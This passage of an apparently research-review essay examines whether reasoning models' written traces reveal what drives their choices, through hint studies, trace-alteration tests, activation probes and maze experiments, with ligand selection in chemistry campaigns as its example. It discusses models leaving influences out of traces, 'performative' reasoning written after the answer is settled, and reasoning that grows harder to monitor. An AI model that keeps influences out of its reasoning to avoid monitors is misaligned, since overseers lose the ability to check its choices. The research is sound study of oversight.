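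OpenAI can read the raw text, and according to its *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's and less likely to include incriminating information. The experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) are more concerned about later models. They fear that Astra's looped design, which passes the network's internal state through the same layers several times, will spread until nobody can read a model's reasoning. METR's argument implies the same for any design that lets a model compute more before it writes. Hints that are hard to use today would become easy, and the model would no longer need to write out how it used them.

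### Long optimisation tasks

A fifty-run optimisation campaign is a long task, but each choice in it may still be easy in METR's sense. Comparing average yields across many runs takes several steps, so a model that does this without a tool will probably write some of them down. Preferring a ligand because its name is familiar, picking the first item in a list, and staying close to the last good result take no steps. A trace is most likely to omit these influences, two of which resemble what Akke and colleagues found when they changed the names in the prompt or removed the table of results.

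A trace can omit an important step even when the reasoning it records is careful. For example, a model might pass over seven ligands whose names it didn't recognise, then compare the remaining five thoroughly. The trace could describe that comparison accurately but leave out the earlier exclusion, so a reader would miss the step that mattered most.

Helpful influences may be especially easy to miss in a trace. In Redwood's experiments, all thirty models mentioned a hint less often when it pointed to the right answer. This was partly because models sometimes solved the question on their own on the second attempt. But after Redwood removed questions that a model could answer without the hint, a median gap of 19 percentage points remained. *Lie to Me* cites a more extreme result from Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints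 but less than 2% of helpful ones. In chemistry, many of the cues a model picks up are helpful, since a ligand is often famous because it works well.

A factor's absence from a trace is therefore weak evidence that it played no part. Suppose a chemist thinks there is a 50% chance that a ligand's fame influenced the model's choice, and that a trace mentions fame only if it had an influence. If the model mentions such influences 70% of the time, a trace that doesn't mention fame lowers the probability to 23%. If it mentions them 35% of the time, as Sonnet 4 did with the earlier-answer hint, the probability falls only to 39%. Ten rounds without a mention would be much stronger evidence if each omission were independent, but a model that leaves out a cue once will probably leave it out again.

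These percentages come from multiple-choice questions, so they can't be used as estimates for a campaign. To get such an estimate, a researcher could add a note to some prompts saying that a colleague likes a certain mediocre ligand, then compare campaigns with and without the note. Because choices vary from run to run, she would need many runs to measure the note's effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the model picks the ligand 10 times in 100 without the note and 40 times in 100 with it. About 30 of the 40 picks are then due to the note. If the traces cite the note for only 20 picks, they must leave out its influence on at least 10 others, although she couldn't tell which ones.

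None of the hint studies described here ran such a test, and it would take a search to find out whether anyone has run one on a real experimental campaign. Akke and colleagues' data could provide a first approximation. GPT-5.4 chose X-Phos about five times as often in default mode as in blind mode, so the information in the default prompt accounts for about four fifths of its default-mode selections. Someone could count how many of the traces for those selections mention the ligand's reputation as a reason. The count would be hard to interpret for GPT-5.4's summaries, but the same comparison would work with the raw text of the three open-weight models.

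## Altered traces and whether the written reasoning produces the answer

In hint studies, researchers change the prompt and check whether the trace mentions the change. To test whether the trace helped produce the answer, they instead leave the prompt alone, alter the trace and see whether the model still gives the same answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the trace short, inserted an error, paraphrased it, or replaced the text with rows of dots. Later work added resampling, in which the model rewrites the trace many times from a chosen sentence onwards.

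### One changed number in a yield calculation

Suppose a reasoning model has to choose between ligands A and B. B has given a yield of 50%. For A, the prompt contains only the raw figures: the chemist started with 2.00 mmol of the limiting reagent, the product weighs 250 mg per mmol, and she isolated 300 mg. The model writes:

1. "I should calculate A's yield before choosing."
2. "The most we could get is 2.00 × 250 = 500 mg."
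3. "300 mg out of 500 mg is 60%."
4. "That beats B's 50%, so use A."

A researcher inserts an error by changing 500 to 750 in line 2, then deletes lines 3 and 4 and lets the model continue. If the model calculates a yield of 40% and picks B, the number in the text helped determine the choice.

If the model still picks A, the lines it writes after the altered one can help explain why. It might write "wait, 2.00 × 250 is 500" and correct the error, which means it read and checked the altered line. It might calculate 40% and pick A anyway, in which case the calculation didn't determine its choice. Or it might write 60% without comment, in which case it probably got the figure from the prompt or from its earlier internal computation. A study that counts only changed answers would treat all three cases as evidence that the model ignored its reasoning, which is wrong for the first case.

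The other tests would work like this:

| Test | Alteration | If the model still picks A | If it now picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Stop after line 2 and ask for the choice | It didn't need to write lines 3 and 4 | The rest of the calculation mattered |
| Paraphrase | Change line 2 to "at most half a gram" | The exact wording didn't matter | The choice depended on more than the meaning |
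| Resampling | Delete line 1 and let the model continue, 100 times | The plan wasn't needed, or the model returned to it | The plan steered the choice |

Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the researcher also has to continue the unaltered trace many times for comparison.

### Short traces from an older model

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wasn't a reasoning model in today's sense, and its prompted traces averaged only four sentences.

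The written reasoning affected answers much more on some tasks than on others. Removing the whole trace changed more than 60% of answers to algebra problems but less than 10% of answers on three sets of school science questions. The tasks ranked similarly when the researchers inserted errors instead. In the trace for one algebra problem, they changed 24% to 20%, and the model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. Since 6% wasn't among the options, it chose 4.67%, although the correct answer of 7.2% was slightly closer.

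Paraphrasing the traces hardly affected accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. Replacing them with rows of dots was no better than having no trace, so the model didn't benefit merely from processing more text. On logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger one. Models also relied more on written steps for harder sums. Both results suggest that a model depends on its text when it can't get the answer without it. The format of the reasoning matters too. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had models break a question into smaller ones. Corrupting that reasoning changed the answer much more often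 than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought.

### Sentences that steer a long trace

A current reasoning model may write hundreds of sentences in a trace, and cutting the trace short can give a misleading picture of which sentences matter. In the yield example, forcing an answer after line 1 would make the plan look useless, because the model hasn't yet done the planned calculation.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this problem by letting the model finish. They used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and 20 traces from ten mathematics problems, with an average of 144 sentences per trace. At each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started without it. From the second group, they used only those in which the replacement sentence had a clearly different meaning. The importance of a sentence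 is the difference between the two distributions of final answers:

$$\text{importance} = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

where $q(a)$ is the share of continuations that reach answer $a$ with the original sentence and $p(a)$ the share with a different one. If the model picks ligand A 90% of the time with the plan in line 1 and 50% of the time without it, the plan's importance is 0.51. If the shares don't change, it is zero.

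When the researchers forced the model to answer immediately, calculations appeared to matter most. When they let it finish reasoning, the most important sentences were plans and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking. This is probably because a model that has a plan will usually do the calculations that follow from it.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal this effect. In this case, the written change of approach altered the outcome, which can't be established by labeling the text alone.

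Bogdan and colleagues used a small sample of problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. This choice favoured their method, because no sentence can have much effect on the answer if the model always gets the problem right. A low score for a sentence is also hard to interpret, since the model may write the same idea two sentences later. They acknowledge that they didn't fully account for conclusions that a model could reach by several routes, or examine how it corrects errors.

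A step's influence on the answer also varies with its position in the trace. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses corrupted steps and measurements of internal states to find where this influence peaks. Young reports that it peaks 70 to 85% of the way through the trace, then keeps falling. The study used only problems that the model had solved correctly.

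### When the model settles on an answer

If late steps have little influence, the model may have settled on its answer earlier. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Theater* with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. A probe read the network's activations, a prompt forced the model to answer immediately, and a monitor model read only the text so far. The monitor could decline to name an answer if the text didn't yet indicate one.

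On MMLU exam questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the monitor could predict the answer. On the harder GPQA science questions, all three started near chance and improved as the trace went on. The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose, with zero meaning that they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the hard questions, GPT-OSS's text reflected its internal progress less closely than DeepSeek-R1's did.

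In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe assigned more than 90% probability to option B before the trace began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction didn't change.

Boppana and colleagues call such text "performative", which suggests that it is written for an audience, but their data show only that the answer was available early. A probe may also find information that the network hasn't yet used, but this is less of a concern here because the forced answers come from the model itself.

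They also looked at reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence began at 90% or more and stayed there. These traces contained 2.0 such moments per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. The figures don't support the abstract's claim that these moments appear "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief. If the traces in both groups were equally long, about a quarter of the moments would come from traces in which the model was confident throughout. Difficult questions may also lead to both more doubt and more phrases like "wait", even if the phrases don't coincide with the doubt.

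DeepSeek-R1's written reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's output on MMLU, but not on GPQA. GPT-OSS's tended to come before the shift. The order also depended on how the researchers defined a shift, so a "wait" in the trace isn't a reliable sign of when the model's internal answer changed.

### Correct answers after irrelevant text

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) at Arizona State University make the strongest sceptical case in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They accept that intermediate text improves performance, but deny that readers can assume it means what it appears to mean. A model trained on human writing will produce phrases such as "aha" because people write them. The text may make a correct answer more likely without being reasoning, just as an odd addition to a prompt sometimes does.

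Their main experiment is reported in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025). They chose the task of finding a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid because software can check every step. A\* is a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the square with the lowest estimated total distance from start to goal. The researchers recorded its steps as text and trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 examples, each with a maze, a trace and a correct path.

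They then made a second training set by swapping the traces between mazes. Each maze kept its own correct path but now came with the search record of a different maze. The table gives the percentage of new mazes that the trained networks solved:

| Training examples | Wilson mazes | Drunkard's Walk caves | Searchformer mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
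| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer, correct traces | 40.8 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer, swapped traces | 45.8 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Wilson mazes have no loops, Searchformer mazes have randomly scattered walls, and the caves come from a random walk that digs through solid rock. The networks trained on swapped traces never produced a valid search record, yet they did about as well as the others on Wilson mazes and far better on Searchformer mazes. The comparison includes a baseline without traces only for Wilson training, so it doesn't show how much the swapped traces helped in the Searchformer case.

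Reinforcement learning then raised the accuracy of the network trained on correct Searchformer traces from 56% to 89% on Searchformer mazes, but the share of its correct answers that came with a fully valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. The Wilson network didn't show this decline.

Kambhampati and colleagues also describe a question-answering experiment with pretrained Llama and Qwen models. Models trained on incorrect intermediate steps paired with correct answers outperformed those trained on correct steps. The group argues that any readable meaning in a trace may be an accident of the training data, and that good answers are no evidence for such meaning. They don't claim that traces never have it.

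That last point is well supported, but the maze results don't show that models in general ignore what they write. The swap changed the text the networks were trained on, not the text in a trained network's context. A network trained on irrelevant text has to find the path without that text's help, but a network trained on correct traces might still rely on them. Corrupting that network's trace while it solves a maze would test this.

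The validity check is also strict, because one illegal step invalidates the whole trace. In the hardest mazes tested, traces ran to more than 4,000 tokens, or roughly 850 steps at five tokens each. If each step had a 99.9% chance of being right, only about 43% of such traces would be fully valid. Among traces with correct answers, 52% were. An invalid trace may therefore be almost entirely correct and still useful to the network.

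Small networks trained on mazes also may not represent large models on long tasks. Valmeekam and colleagues chose small networks because checking the traces of a model like DeepSeek-R1 is nearly impossible. They report largely consistent results after training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same kind of data, but this doesn't test other kinds of problems. On hard science questions, DeepSeek-R1's forced answers started near chance and improved at about the same rate as a reader's ability to predict the answer from the text. In the *Thought Anchors* experiments, replacing one sentence with another of different meaning could change the outcome. METR's hardest clues also led models to write out the steps. The content of a trace seems to matter when a model can't solve a problem without writing, though none of these results shows that it matters in every trace.

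### Influence without accuracy, and accuracy without influence

A false sentence in a trace can still influence a model's later choices. Suppose a model picks X-Phos because it comes first in the list, then writes "I chose X-Phos because it tolerates heat". If the model sets the temperature to 120 °C with that sentence in the trace and 90 °C without it, the false reason has influenced the choice of temperature.

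Conversely, a model that had already chosen ligand A for its high yield could report that reason accurately, yet deleting the sentence would not change the answer. Lanham and colleagues also accept that reasoning written after the conclusion can be faithful, though they think there is less reason to expect it to be.

Studies sometimes use "faithful" both for traces whose text affects the answer and for traces that reveal what prompted their reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava take traces that fail to mention a hint, replace each with three dots, and count the original trace as faithful if the answer changes. This is a reasonable test of whether the text affected the answer, but a trace can pass it without revealing that the hint prompted its argument.

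A researcher studying strategy needs evidence from altering both the trace and the prompt. Altering the trace can show whether a stated plan affects the next experiment. To test whether the model adopted the plan for the reason it gives, the researcher has to change that reason in the prompt, for example by changing a yield in the table.

### Altering a trace during a campaign

The tests above end with a single answer. In an experimental campaign, new results arrive after every batch and can correct an altered trace or hide its effect. The replays in Corral changed thoughts, actions and results together, while Akke and colleagues removed past data and left the model to write its own reasoning, so neither study isolates the effect of the written reasoning.

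The reaction datasets that Akke and colleagues used would suit a better test, because software can look up the result of any experiment in them. Suppose an open-weight model writes in round three, "Ligand C has failed twice, so drop it." A researcher could resample that sentence until its meaning changes, for example to "C may need more heat", and then let the model finish the batch. Resampling avoids inserting text that the model would never have written. If the share of batches with C rose from 30% to 50%, she would need about 90 continuations of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. She should also paraphrase the original sentence to check that editing alone doesn't change the batch.

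The altered sentence could affect round four because it is still in the model's context, or because it changed the round-three batch and so produced different data. To separate these effects, the researcher could keep the altered sentence but restore the original batch and its results. Any remaining difference in round four would come from the text. She could then restore the original sentence and supply the results of the altered batch, which would measure the effect of the data. The first comparison can find an effect only if the scaffold keeps earlier reasoning in the context.

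The type of alteration also matters. If she changes a yield in the trace from 60% to 16% while the results table still contains 60%, a model that returns to 60% is working correctly. Changing a plan or hypothesis tests the reasoning better because nothing in the table directly contradicts the change. She should follow both kinds of change for several rounds, since a good experimenter would drop a bad hypothesis once the evidence went against it.

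Kambhampati and colleagues exempt tool calls and their results from their scepticism because these have a meaning outside the model. Even a sceptic can therefore accept a campaign's proposed experiments and measured yields as evidence, but it is still unclear what the text between them contributes. An easy first step would be to interrupt the model at several points in each round and ask for that round's batch of experiments. If it proposes the same batch before writing anything, the new trace wasn't needed to produce it, though the latest results or the reasoning from earlier rounds may have been.
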